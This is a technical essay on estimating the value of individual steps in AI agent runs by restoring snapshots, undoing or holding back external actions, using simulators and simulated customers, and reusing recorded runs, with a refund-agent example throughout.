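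The company also has to control the machine. OpenClaw, for example, runs on the user's own device, so the company would need the user to upload a copy of their files and perhaps of their computer's memory. Even on its own servers, the company needs the right to keep the data. A memory snapshot may contain passwords, customer records and documents unrelated to the task. Intercom trains on de-identified records, but removing names from a snapshot could change how the restored programs run and so introduce restoration error.

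Finally, the trainer must still be able to check whether a branch succeeded. A coding task's tests can be saved with the snapshot and run months later. But some rewards depend on what users do next, such as whether a customer reopens a refund case or a programmer keeps the agent's edits, and no user sees the result of a branch. The trainer would have to use another check for these tasks, and would then be estimating the state's value under a different reward.

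### The cost of one 100-step run

Suppose a trainer wants eight rollouts for every state in a 100-step run. The final reward already gives the value after the last step, which leaves the 100 states before each step, or 800 rollouts. If the continuations end at about the same point as the original run, the number of steps is:

$$8 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) = 8 \times 5{,}050 = 40{,}400$$

That is as many as in 404 complete runs. In Liu and colleagues' results, Kimi K3, a large language model, averaged 115 steps per attempt on DeepSWE and about 89,000 tokens per step, including the context it rereads each time. At that rate, the rollouts would use roughly 3.6 billion tokens, about three times as many as Kimi K3 needed for one attempt at each of the benchmark's 113 tasks. The total would be higher if later steps have longer contexts. With only eight rollouts per state, the individual advantage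 estimates would still be very noisy.

Valuing only four steps, with eight rollouts before and after each, would take at most 64 rollouts. This is probably the more realistic option, but the trainer would need a good way to choose the steps.

The storage needed depends mainly on whether the snapshots include memory. The estimates below use the 8 GB of memory that Dong and colleagues gave each virtual machine and the average changes they measured. The estimates also assume a 10 GB disk and leave out the initial disk image, which many runs can share.

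| What the company saves after each step | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All of the memory | 800 GB | 800 TB |
| One full copy of the memory, then the changes | 105 GB | 105 TB |
| Changes to the disk only | 50 MB | 50 GB |

The middle row is especially rough because Dong and colleagues measured the 12.2% change in the agent's processes, not the whole machine. An agent that works with large datasets would also write far more to disk than one that edits code. For tasks that meet SPROUT's rules, though, storage would cost little, and the rollouts would be the main expense.

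None of these papers reports saving snapshots during real use and branching from them later. The largest system they mention is DSec, DeepSeek's production platform for training agents. According to Dong and colleagues, it hosts over 380,000 sandboxes at once but does not restore running ones to earlier states.

In deployment, snapshots are best suited to self-contained jobs on a company's own servers, such as coding tasks that need no network and come with tests. The DeepSWE tasks in Liu and colleagues' experiments ran offline. In the refund case, a snapshot could restore the sandbox to the moment before the script ran, but every rollout from there would still have to email the customer.

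## What can be done about remote services and other people?

A snapshot of the agent's machine does not capture anything outside that machine. In the refund case, the order record is in the company's database, the email is in the customer's inbox, a bank has processed the payment, and the customer remembers what happened. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, notes that an agent cannot simply undo such commitments, because it does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offer any way to roll back.

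A trainer could try to undo each remote change, hold remote actions back, or give every branch its own copy of the service.

### What each kind of checkpoint leaves inconsistent

Wu and colleagues tested 1,735 executions and found that the results depended heavily on what each checkpoint covered. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own records, such as the conversation and workflow progress. Hermes and Cline save project files, and E2B saves a whole machine. The last column gives the likely effect on a step value.

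| Inconsistency after rollback | Framework records | Project files | Whole machine | Error in the step value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state is missing | 90.5% | 77.5% | 0% | Too low if the agent has lost work, too high if later progress survives |
| Saved parts come from different moments | 0% | 70.5% | 0% | Usually too low, for example if the notes record a fix that the files lack |
| The outside world has changed | 14.3% | 6.3% | 15.9% | Either direction |
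| The rerun takes a different course | 72.6% | 71.3% | 50.4% | Only sampling error, if the trainer counts every rollout |
| An outside effect has no record | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.3% | Too low if the agent pays twice, too high if the first payment already solved the problem |

Checkpoint timing also mattered. CrewAI saved its state at the start of each task, before the agent had relied on anything external, and had no external mismatches. LangGraph saved after every stage and had mismatches in 28.5% of executions. Estimating step values requires checkpoints throughout the run, so LangGraph's figure is more relevant.

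### How Planarian undoes a database change

*Planarian* combines snapshots of the sandbox with a log of compensating actions, each of which reverses one change to a remote service. It works as follows:

1. The agent's requests to the service pass through a proxy, which rejects any request that it could not reverse.
2. For a database change, the proxy copies the affected rows, makes the change and notes which rows it touched. The database completes all three operations or none of them.
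3. The proxy adds the compensating action to its log.
4. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for any running calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, saves its files and processes, and records the current position in the log.
5. To roll back, it stops the sandbox, runs every compensating action logged since that position in reverse order, and then restores the files and processes.

Changes must be undone from latest to earliest because later changes can build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent changes an order's status from "open" to "refunded" and then to "closed". Undoing the latest change first restores "refunded" and then "open". Undoing the earliest first would set the status to "open" and then back to "refunded".

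With this method, several rollouts can use one database in turn, but not at the same time, because each one's changes would be visible to the others. Planarian's fork operation therefore copies only the sandbox. If the service offers nothing better than compensation, Planarian blocks the new sandbox from using the proxy. Parallel branches need a database that supports branching, such as Neon or Dolt. Otherwise, a trainer would have to run the rollouts one after another and roll back between them. The trainer would also have to clear the agent's memory of earlier attempts, because Planarian deliberately keeps it.

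The prototype can undo only database commands written in SQL and sent through one tool. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or write. The refund case meets neither condition, because the agent sends email and staff edit the same records.

To test remote recovery, the researchers recorded an agent's requests on 50 PostgreSQL database tasks and replayed them with and without Planarian. They took a snapshot after each request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. Planarian added only 3% to the total time, but the evaluation gives no rate of successful recovery and does not compare how often agents succeed from restored and original states.

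### Undoing is weaker than restoring

Research on automated planning has a strict definition of reversibility, which *POLAR* (2026), a paper on blocking risky tool calls, takes as its starting point. An action $a$ is reversible if some sequence of further actions $\pi$ leads back to the earlier state $s$:

$$\exists\, \pi : \; T(T(s, a), \pi) = s$$

Here $T$ gives the state that results from an action or a sequence of actions. No sequence of actions can restore $s$ after the email has been read, because $s$ includes what the customer knows. A second email can apologise for the first, but the customer will still have read the first. The company may be able to reverse the refund and correct the balance, but the customer may already have seen the money arrive and spent it.

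*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Planarian's log can meet the first two for a database row. It cannot ensure the third, because a customer may check an order's status online before the rollback.

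Exact restoration can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the file. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the second writer's work, but when both had edited the same line, the merge made no changes. In a database test, undoing the creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database matched its original state, so a check on the restored state would have passed despite the loss.

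A company can refuse to roll back whenever someone else has made changes. This protects the data but removes the busiest cases from the trainer's sample, and those cases may succeed at a different rate from the rest.

In database research, a saga is a series of operations with compensating actions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that sagas are designed to use compensation instead of a true rollback, and describes this as weaker than prevention for irreversible payments and messages.

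### Holding actions back

One way to prevent an unwanted effect is to delay it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip and then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the agent make the reservations at once, because it can cancel them later, possibly for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the whole plan succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If a booking fails, it cancels the reservations and discards the email.

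Mohammadi and colleagues tested several methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had chosen another plan:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and rerunning | 200 |
| Atomix, email held back | 0 |
| Atomix, email wrongly classified | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows that its protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

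*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks. It writes file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and puts messages and other external actions in an outbox. It releases them only after checking the task as a whole. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), a proposal for adding branching to operating systems, so far isolates only files and leaves buffering network actions to future work.

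Holding external actions back protects the customer but cuts the rollout short. Each branch can write its email, but it only gets a notice that the email is queued. The customer never replies and the case never closes, so the trainer gets no reward from which to estimate step values. Holding actions back works better when the external action comes last and a checker can judge it from its content, as when an agent drafts and submits a report.

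Delays can also affect the original run. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that the state an agent saw when planning an action may have changed by the time the action takes effect. Blocking the action after any change would be too strict, because some updates to a record don't affect whether the action is still safe.

*ACRFence* (2026) deals with actions that have already happened. It logs each irreversible call with the response it received. If the agent makes an equivalent call after a rollback, ACRFence returns the recorded response instead of repeating the action. It blocks a call with a different meaning until someone explicitly starts a new branch. A rollout that repeats a refund call exactly could therefore continue without issuing a second refund. But a trainer who wants to know whether a better-worded email would have helped needs the customer's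 response to that email, and the log has only the response to the original.

### Giving each branch its own copy

Neon can create branches of a PostgreSQL database that share unchanged data, and Dolt keeps versions of a database much as Git does for code. If eight rollouts each had their own copy of the database from the moment of the original step, they could run at once without affecting one another or the company's records. To use this on deployment runs, the company would have to run such a database and keep the versions that the rollouts would start from.

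Even a perfect copy preserves only the starting point. In the original run, staff and other programs kept changing the database, and a colleague might have approved the refund. If nobody works on the copy, that approval never comes, and the estimated value will be too low.

Companies can also keep test versions of other services, such as a payment account that moves no money or a mail server that delivers only to test inboxes. A rollout can then send the email and issue the refund without harming anyone. But someone or something still has to play the customer, and the estimate depends on how realistic the replies are.

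### Why branching against live services is usually unacceptable

Without copies or held actions, each of $K$ rollouts could send a real email or make a real payment. A customer who wanted help with a bill did not agree to take part in the other $K-1$ attempts. Trying to undo the extra actions afterward would give the customer apologies and reversed payments to deal with as well. If a task involves deleting records or changing who has access to an account, a single extra rollout could do serious damage.

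The resulting estimates would be poor as well, because the customer remembers the earlier rollouts. Suppose the state before the email has a value of 0.85, and every extra email the customer has already received lowers the chance of success by 0.03, a figure invented for illustration. If the rollouts run one after another, the average estimate is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{V}] = 0.85 - 0.03 \times \frac{K-1}{2}$$

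The average estimate is about 0.75 with eight rollouts and about 0.57 with twenty. This error grows with each rollout, unlike the restoration error from a fixed but inaccurate copy.

Sending each customer one of two acceptable emails, chosen at random, avoids the need to reset a customer's state, but it estimates the average effect over many customers rather than the value of one particular state.

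*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), an early paper on agents that search by trying several paths, concluded that real deployment would require limiting the search to non-destructive actions. It gave placing an online order as an example of an action that is hard to undo.

### Which branches can a trainer trust?

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how well someone can recover from them. The table below combines their last two, "hard to recover" and "irreversible", because a trainer should avoid both on a live service.

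| Kind of action | Typical examples | Can a trainer trust a branch that contains it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up an order, searching documents | Yes, if the data is the same as in the original run |
| Reversible | Editing a private file, changing a record that nobody else uses | Yes, if the saved state is complete and nobody has seen or built on the change |
| Compensable | Reserving a room with free cancellation, issuing a refund the company can reclaim | Only if what remains after compensation does not affect the reward |
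| Irreversible or hard to recover | Sending an email, publishing a document, deleting data without a backup | Not on a live service |

A tool's name is often not enough to classify its action as reversible or irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Closing a tab could therefore fall into either category, depending on the browser and the page.

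Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use, and 333 had no effect on outside state. Of the 203 that did, only 49 were restorable or compensable, while 39 were hard to recover from and 115 were irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when one author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a class harder to undo. The counts also cover available tools, so they don't show how often agents use each kind.

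If the connection drops while an agent is issuing a refund, for example, the payment may or may not have gone through. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, explain that a saved state can then be valid but still unsuitable for a retry. A trainer should exclude such states from branching until someone has checked what happened.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that tries to recognise destructive actions itself. Before acting, it treats most button clicks as potentially destructive, except those on buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". Afterwards, it checks whether the browser sent a request that normally only reads data or one that normally changes it. After a destructive action, it discards every earlier state and restarts its search from the current page.

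This rule suits an agent that needs to find one successful path. But a trainer estimating a step value has to run each rollout to the end, so every later action matters too. A rollout that starts with a harmless order lookup can end with a real payment. If each step has a 5% chance of being irreversible, a 20-step rollout has a 64% chance of including at least one irreversible step.

Branching is therefore most reliable for tasks that stay read-only or reversible until the end, such as correcting records in a private copy of a database and then running an automatic check. In the refund case, the reward depends on how the customer reacts, so fresh rollouts need a substitute for the customer.

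## Can a simulator stand in for the real environment?

In a simulator, the refund agent emails simulated customers and issues simulated refunds. Branching therefore does no harm, and a trainer can run as many rollouts as the estimate needs. The accuracy of the step values depends on how closely the simulated responses match real ones.

### Four kinds of simulator

A working copy of a service runs real code on realistic data. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, for example, agents serve customers of an airline and an online shop by changing records in a database. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators that produce text, describes AWM, a system that gives each of over 1,000 artificial environments its own database. A refund stays in the records because the program has stored it. But someone has to build each copy, and it covers only behaviour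 that follows rules precise enough to program.

When no copy of the environment exists, a language model can make up the tool responses. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives a model the interaction so far, a description of the tools, an example run and the expected response format. The model then writes what the tool might have returned, without consulting a database.

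Learned world models are trained on recorded interactions to predict the next response. They suit services with large logs and can learn undocumented behaviour.

A simulated user is usually a language model told to play a customer with a particular goal. In the refund case, a trainer might combine a working copy of the order database with a simulated customer.

### What a simulated rollout estimates

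Rollouts in a simulator $M$ that start from the recorded text $h$ estimate the value in the simulator's world:

$$V_M^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, M}\left[R(\tau) \mid h_t = h\right]$$

The gap between $V_M$ and the real value $V$ is a restoration error. Its maximum size depends on how much simulated responses differ from real ones and how many steps remain.

To measure the difference at one step, take the real and simulated distributions of responses to the same action after the same history. Their total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. Suppose this distance is at most $e$ at every step, $H$ steps remain, and the final reward lies between 0 and 1. The bound then follows from running a real and a simulated rollout side by side:

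1. Both rollouts use the same random numbers for the agent's choices, so the agent acts identically as long as the two histories match.
2. At each step, it is possible to draw the two responses together so that they differ with probability at most $e$.
3. The chance that the histories differ anywhere in $H$ steps is therefore at most $1-(1-e)^H$, which is no more than $He$.
4. If the histories never differ, the rewards are equal. If they do differ, the rewards are at most 1 apart.

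This gives:

$$\left|V_M^{\pi}(h) - V^{\pi}(h)\right| \leq 1-(1-e)^H \leq He$$

With 20 steps and $e = 0.02$, $He$ allows an error of 0.4, and the tighter expression allows 0.33. Either error could reverse the sign of the email's advantage, which is −0.15. To guarantee the correct sign, each value's error must stay below 0.075, which would require $e$ to be below about 0.004 over 20 steps.

The actual error is often much smaller than the bound, because the bound assumes that every wrong response changes the outcome, and always in the same direction. A wrong delivery date, for example, may not affect a refund. But the bound holds only if $e$ covers every state the rollouts can reach, and a simulator that is accurate on recorded runs may be inaccurate after an action that nobody has tried. The derivation also assumes that the same checker scores both rollouts. If the simulator determines whether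 the customer reopens the case, any mistakes it makes there add to the error.

### When errors cancel between branches

As with any restored state, errors in the two values cancel in the advantage only if they are equal. The invented figures below show two simulators that both make the refund case too easy:

| | Real value | Simulator with a fast bank | Simulator with a forgiving customer |
|---|---|---|---|
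| Before the email | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| After the email | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Change | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

In the first simulator, refunds reach the customer sooner than they really do, which raises both values by 0.10, so the errors cancel. In the second, the customer hardly minds bad wording, so the email looks almost harmless. Errors tend to cancel when the wrongly simulated part of the environment affects both branches in the same way, and to remain when the action's effect depends on that part. A simulated customer may therefore be good enough for comparing two database queries but not two emails.

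Chance differences between the branches are a separate problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires two compared rollouts to share the same hidden background facts. If the customer's bank is disputing the charge in only one branch, the difference in outcome does not measure the effect of the email.

Sharing random numbers between branches reduces the differences caused by chance. *Same Luck, Different Choice* proves that this multiplies the variance of an estimated advantage by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the branches' outcomes. In its search tasks, the share of credit estimates with the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%. But sharing random numbers does not correct a biased simulator. If the simulated customer is too forgiving in both branches, their outcomes will agree closely and the estimated advantage will still be wrong.

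### How accurate are simulated tools?

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that shares some authors with the survey, measured both single responses and whole tasks. The researchers recorded tens of thousands of GPT-4o runs in each of four text environments and trained small language models as world models to predict the next response. Seven agents then attempted tasks in both the original environment and the world model. Finally, the researchers replayed the actions from the simulated runs in the original environment.

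The results below are for the world model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The success rates are averages over the seven agents.

| Environment | Next response exactly right | Success in the original | Success in the world model | Success when replayed in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
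| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The TextWorld accuracy is probably an underestimate, because a response can describe the right state in different words. For WebShop, an error rate of 21% per response would make the bound useless after five steps. Average success differed by only about eight points, however, so many of the wrong responses evidently did not change the outcome.

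Individual agents show larger errors than the averages do. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 66.0% of tasks in the original environment and 45.6% in the world model, while GPT-4 Turbo went from 36.8% to 50.0%. The world model reversed the order of the two agents even though it got 98.6% of single responses right. Some of this may be chance, but a trainer who wants to compare actions needs a simulator that preserves this kind of ranking.

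Weaker agents often did worse because their behaviour was less like the GPT-4o runs in the training data. Li and colleagues tested this in SciWorld by dividing the success rate of an agent's replayed runs by its success rate in the original environment. With a world model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the model was trained on the same number of runs from four different agents. Branching is difficult for the same reason, because it tries alternatives to what the agent did, some of which rarely appear in the logs.

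Real responses can help keep a simulation accurate. In WebShop, the main difficulty was inventing plausible search results. When the simulation started from real results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A trainer could do something similar by sending read-only queries to the real service and simulating only the actions that change its state.

Language models are also worst at predicting those changes. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading models on predicting how an environment's state would change. They did much worse on operations that altered the state than on those that left it alone, which the paper calls the "state-change cliff". It also describes silent drift, in which the simulated records gradually become wrong without any visible error. For the refund agent, a simulated order lookup might look convincing, but a lookup after the refund might still show the old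 balance. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, language models also often miss the knock-on effects of an action in a company's systems.

Textual similarity is a poor test of whether a simulator's mistakes matter. The survey describes predictions for WebShop that closely matched the real page but left out the product the agent needed. It also describes predictions that were worded quite differently from the real response but led the agent to the correct action. One method, BehR, instead compares how likely an agent is to take the recorded next action after the predicted response and after the real one. This is closer to what step-value estimation requires, but it covers only one action at a time.

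### Simulated customers are too cooperative

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated users with 451 people, who played the customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2, the agent throughout, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people.

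The simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A person might ask for help with a return and wait to be asked for details, while a simulated customer often supplied a name, email address and order number in the first message.

A simulator that makes the agent fail more often is not necessarily more realistic. Agents succeed less often with UserLM-8B, a model trained on real conversations to write the user's side, than with ordinary simulated users. In their survey, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model exposes weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B resembled people less than GPT-4o did overall, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.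 They attribute the lower success rates to its difficulty following the role-playing instructions.

Prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like the human participants did not solve the problem either. In a trial on 50 tasks, some of its behaviors became closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The size and direction of the error also depend on the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Tests with simulated users understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American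 Vernacular English and Indian English.

If the same pattern holds within a task, it will distort step values. When a clumsy email turns a fairly easy case into a harder one, the simulator would overestimate the value before the email and underestimate it afterward, so the email would look more harmful than it was. A forgiving simulated customer would make the email look less harmful than it was. Without a direct test, a trainer can't tell which error is larger.

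The reward also needs checking. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the database ends in the expected state. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a 1. In the refund case, the simulated customer must both converse realistically and be as likely as a real customer to reopen the case later.

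### Better training is not evidence of accurate values

Training in a simulator can work well. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduces DreamGym, in which a language model reasons about each action's effect and produces the next state and reward. On WebArena, a set of web tasks poorly suited to reinforcement learning, agents trained with DreamGym beat all baselines by over 30%. On tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but expensive, they matched GRPO and PPO using only synthetic interactions.

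*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* uses one model to generate both the tool responses and the rewards. Li and colleagues report in their survey that agents trained this way did better on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, than agents trained in the real environment. They suggest that the simulated responses were more consistent and easier to explore.

The OfficeBench result shows why training gains cannot establish that a simulator's step values are accurate. No simulator can match the real environment's values better than the real environment itself, so the simulator's advantage must have come from something else, such as clearer feedback. Training also averages over many steps, so it can succeed even when many individual values are wrong.

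World models have also helped with a single decision. In WebShop, placing an order ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. Errors had little chance to build up because the simulation covered only one step. They could build up more when simulating a refund case, where an email sent early may affect a week of later events.

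The most relevant evidence about a simulated user would be how well an agent trained with it works with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects this. A good result would show that the simulator was useful in training, but not that it gave the right value for each message.

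### Using the recorded run to constrain the simulator

An ordinary simulator invents the customer afresh in every rollout. But a deployment log contains evidence about the actual customer, including messages sent after the step in question. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) sets out a way to use such evidence. It requires a structural causal model, in which a fixed function determines the next state from the current state, the action and some hidden factors $u_t$:

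$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ covers everything outside the agent's control, such as the customer's patience or a delay at the bank. The method has three stages:

1. Infer the hidden factors from the whole recorded run, by drawing $\hat{u}$ from $p(u \mid \text{recorded run})$.
2. Replace the recorded action with the alternative.
3. Simulate forward with the same $\hat{u}$, letting the policy choose the later actions.

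Suppose half of all customers are patient. A patient customer replies politely to the clumsy email 90% of the time and an impatient one 30% of the time. If the log shows a polite reply, the chance that this customer is patient rises from 50% to 75%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

Suppose a clearer email would satisfy every patient customer and 80% of impatient ones. An ordinary simulator would give the email a value of 0.90, but the estimate for this customer is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.95$.

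An angry reply would instead lower the chance of patience to 12.5% and the estimate to 0.825. Since 60% of customers reply politely, the average over all runs is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.825 = 0.90$, the same as before. A trainer must therefore include runs of both kinds, because using only those with polite replies would overestimate the value of the clearer email.

This method assumes that $f$ correctly describes how each type of customer reacts to each email. The log can improve the trainer's guess about the customer, but it contains no reaction to the email the agent did not send. The method also assumes that the hidden factors do not depend on the agent's policy. If a colleague saw a fraud flag and overrode the agent, the model would have to include the colleague's decision.

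Even unlimited data may not identify the right causal model. Suppose two emails each succeed with half of all customers. They might succeed with the same half or with opposite halves. Each customer receives only one email, so both possibilities produce the same data, even in a randomised trial. But if the first email succeeds with a customer, the second would also have succeeded under the same-half model and would have failed under the opposite-halves model.

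*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) deals with this by choosing a particular model. For each random event, the model adds a separate random number to the log-probability of each possible outcome, and the outcome with the highest total occurs. When the action changes, the probabilities change but the random numbers stay the same. *Same Luck, Different Choice* uses this construction to share random numbers between branches. The construction makes the calculation definite, but the choice of model is still an assumption.

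The choice of causal model matters less for training than for explaining a single case. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Look Back* that any causal model with the correct response probabilities gives an unbiased policy gradient, and that the choice among such models affects only how noisy the gradient is. If a learned model is imperfect, the gradient's bias is at most proportional to the model's average error in predicting a branch's reward.

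The counterfactual world model was tested on simple decision problems and on the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser, where the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. An ordinary world model must generate the obstacles ahead, while the counterfactual one keeps those from the recorded run and changes only the player's action. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average over 15 training runs, compared with 7.9% for those trained with the ordinary one. However, results with the ordinary model varied so much between runs that the difference in averages is uncertain.

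The method suits the game because jumping does not change which obstacles appear, whereas emails do change how customers behave. Kim and colleagues can guarantee less noise only when luck that affects all actions equally is large compared with luck that changes the actions' relative effects. In their main result, that ratio has to be about 3.8 with four runs per comparison. In the refund case, the method should therefore work best for background facts, such as whether the customer's bank had already opened a dispute.

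As a rough approximation, a trainer could show the simulated customer the full log. If the real customer mentioned the dispute on the second day, the simulated one would have that information from the start. But a language model given the real reply may repeat it even when a different email should have led to a different reply. This would make the two emails' effects look more alike than they are.

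### Testing a simulator against real branches

Zhang recommends labelling model-based estimates as "model-relative or proxy estimates" unless someone has calibrated them against restored states. A trainer could do this on tasks that allow exact restoration, such as coding without network access:

1. Select intermediate states from many runs, without looking at how the runs ended.
2. Restore each state and run two independent sets of $K$ real branches, which give the estimates $\hat{V}_A$ and $\hat{V}_B$.
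3. Run $K$ simulated branches from the same state to get $\hat{V}_M$.
4. Compare the simulator's disagreement with the first real set against the disagreement between the two real sets.

The disagreement between the two real sets is the noise floor. If the simulator's value is off by $b$, and a single rollout's reward has variance $\sigma^2$ in the real environment and $\sigma_M^2$ in the simulator, then:

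$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{V}_A - \hat{V}_B)^2\right] = \frac{2\sigma^2}{K} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{V}_M - \hat{V}_A)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma^2}{K}$$

If the two variances are similar, subtracting the first quantity from the second leaves $b^2$, the squared error of the simulator.

With 32 branches per set and success rates near 50%, two real sets typically differ by about 0.125. A simulator that is off by 0.10 would typically differ from a real set by about 0.16. The gap between 0.125 and 0.16 is too small to notice at one state, but it would be clear in an average over 200 states.

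The trainer should repeat the comparison for advantages, because errors in values may cancel or add up. For example, the trainer could count how often the simulator and the real branches give an action's advantage opposite signs, and how often the two real sets do. The trainer should separate the results for early and late steps, easy and hard states, and common and rare actions, because a simulator that overestimates values in easy states and underestimates them in hard ones could have an average error of zero.

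Nobody appears to have published this test for a simulator of tools or users. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a critic, using 16 real continuations per plan as the reference. *From Word to World* compares success rates on whole tasks, so it cannot show whether the values of intermediate states are right.

The study by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to answering this question for simulated users, because it also measures how much results vary between groups of real people. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates within each level. The average gap in success rate between separate groups of people was 0.081. The gap between people and simulated users was 0.096 for GPT-4o and 0.172 for GPT-5.1. GPT-4o came close to the human baseline even though its writing was quite unlike a person's. But every conversation began at the start of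 a task, and errors on individual tasks could cancel out within a level.

Robotics researchers have more experience with paired tests of this kind. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) judges a simulator partly by whether it ranks robot policies in the same order as real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents in the physical world, describes SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. When simulated outcomes predicted the real ones poorly, adding simulated trials gave no more precision than using the real trials alone. These methods evaluate whole policies, though, and a simulator could rank policies correctly while misjudging individual steps.

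A calibration test on restorable tasks also cannot validate a simulated customer, because no one can restore a real customer to an earlier state. The company could instead randomly send each real customer one of two acceptable emails and check whether the simulator predicts the difference in success rates. With 400 customers per email, a measured difference of 0.15 would have a margin of error of about 0.06. This would test only the simulator's average prediction for those two emails at that stage of a case, so the company would need new trials for other kinds of message.

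## Can recorded runs replace fresh branches?

A company can't send the same customer two different first emails, but it may have records of thousands of other customers, some of whom received a different email. Their replies are real, so nobody has to simulate them. However, each recorded ending followed one particular history and action. A trainer who wants the value of a different action, or of the same action under a newer policy, has to decide which recorded endings to use and how much weight to give each.

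### Stitching a new action onto an old run

The simplest approach is to change one step of a recorded run and assume the rest would have happened anyway. In the refund case, the trainer would replace the clumsy email with a clear one and keep the customer's reply, the refund and the final reward. Every alternative email then earns the same reward, so the trainer can't tell which is better. To get different rewards, the trainer has to take the ending from another run and assume it would also have followed the new email in this one.

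Developers make a similar assumption when they use logs to test routers, which choose a language model for each request. *The Replay Gap* checked it for routers that switch models partway through a coding task:

1. One model attempted a SWE-bench task from start to finish.
2. The test software chose points 30% and 70% of the way through the run. For each point, it started a fresh container and re-executed the recorded commands.
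3. A different model continued from the rebuilt point in one branch, and the original model continued in another. The same-model branch was a control, showing how much two runs differ without a switch.

The experiment used 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and produced 717 scored branches. The table shows the share of the original run's remaining actions that each branch repeated before its first different action. The recorded run was still a valid guide only for these repeated actions.

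| Branching point | Switch from 4B to 14B | 4B control | Switch from 14B to 4B | 14B control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the run | 3.2% | 27.3% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| 70% of the run | 34.4% | 62.7% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

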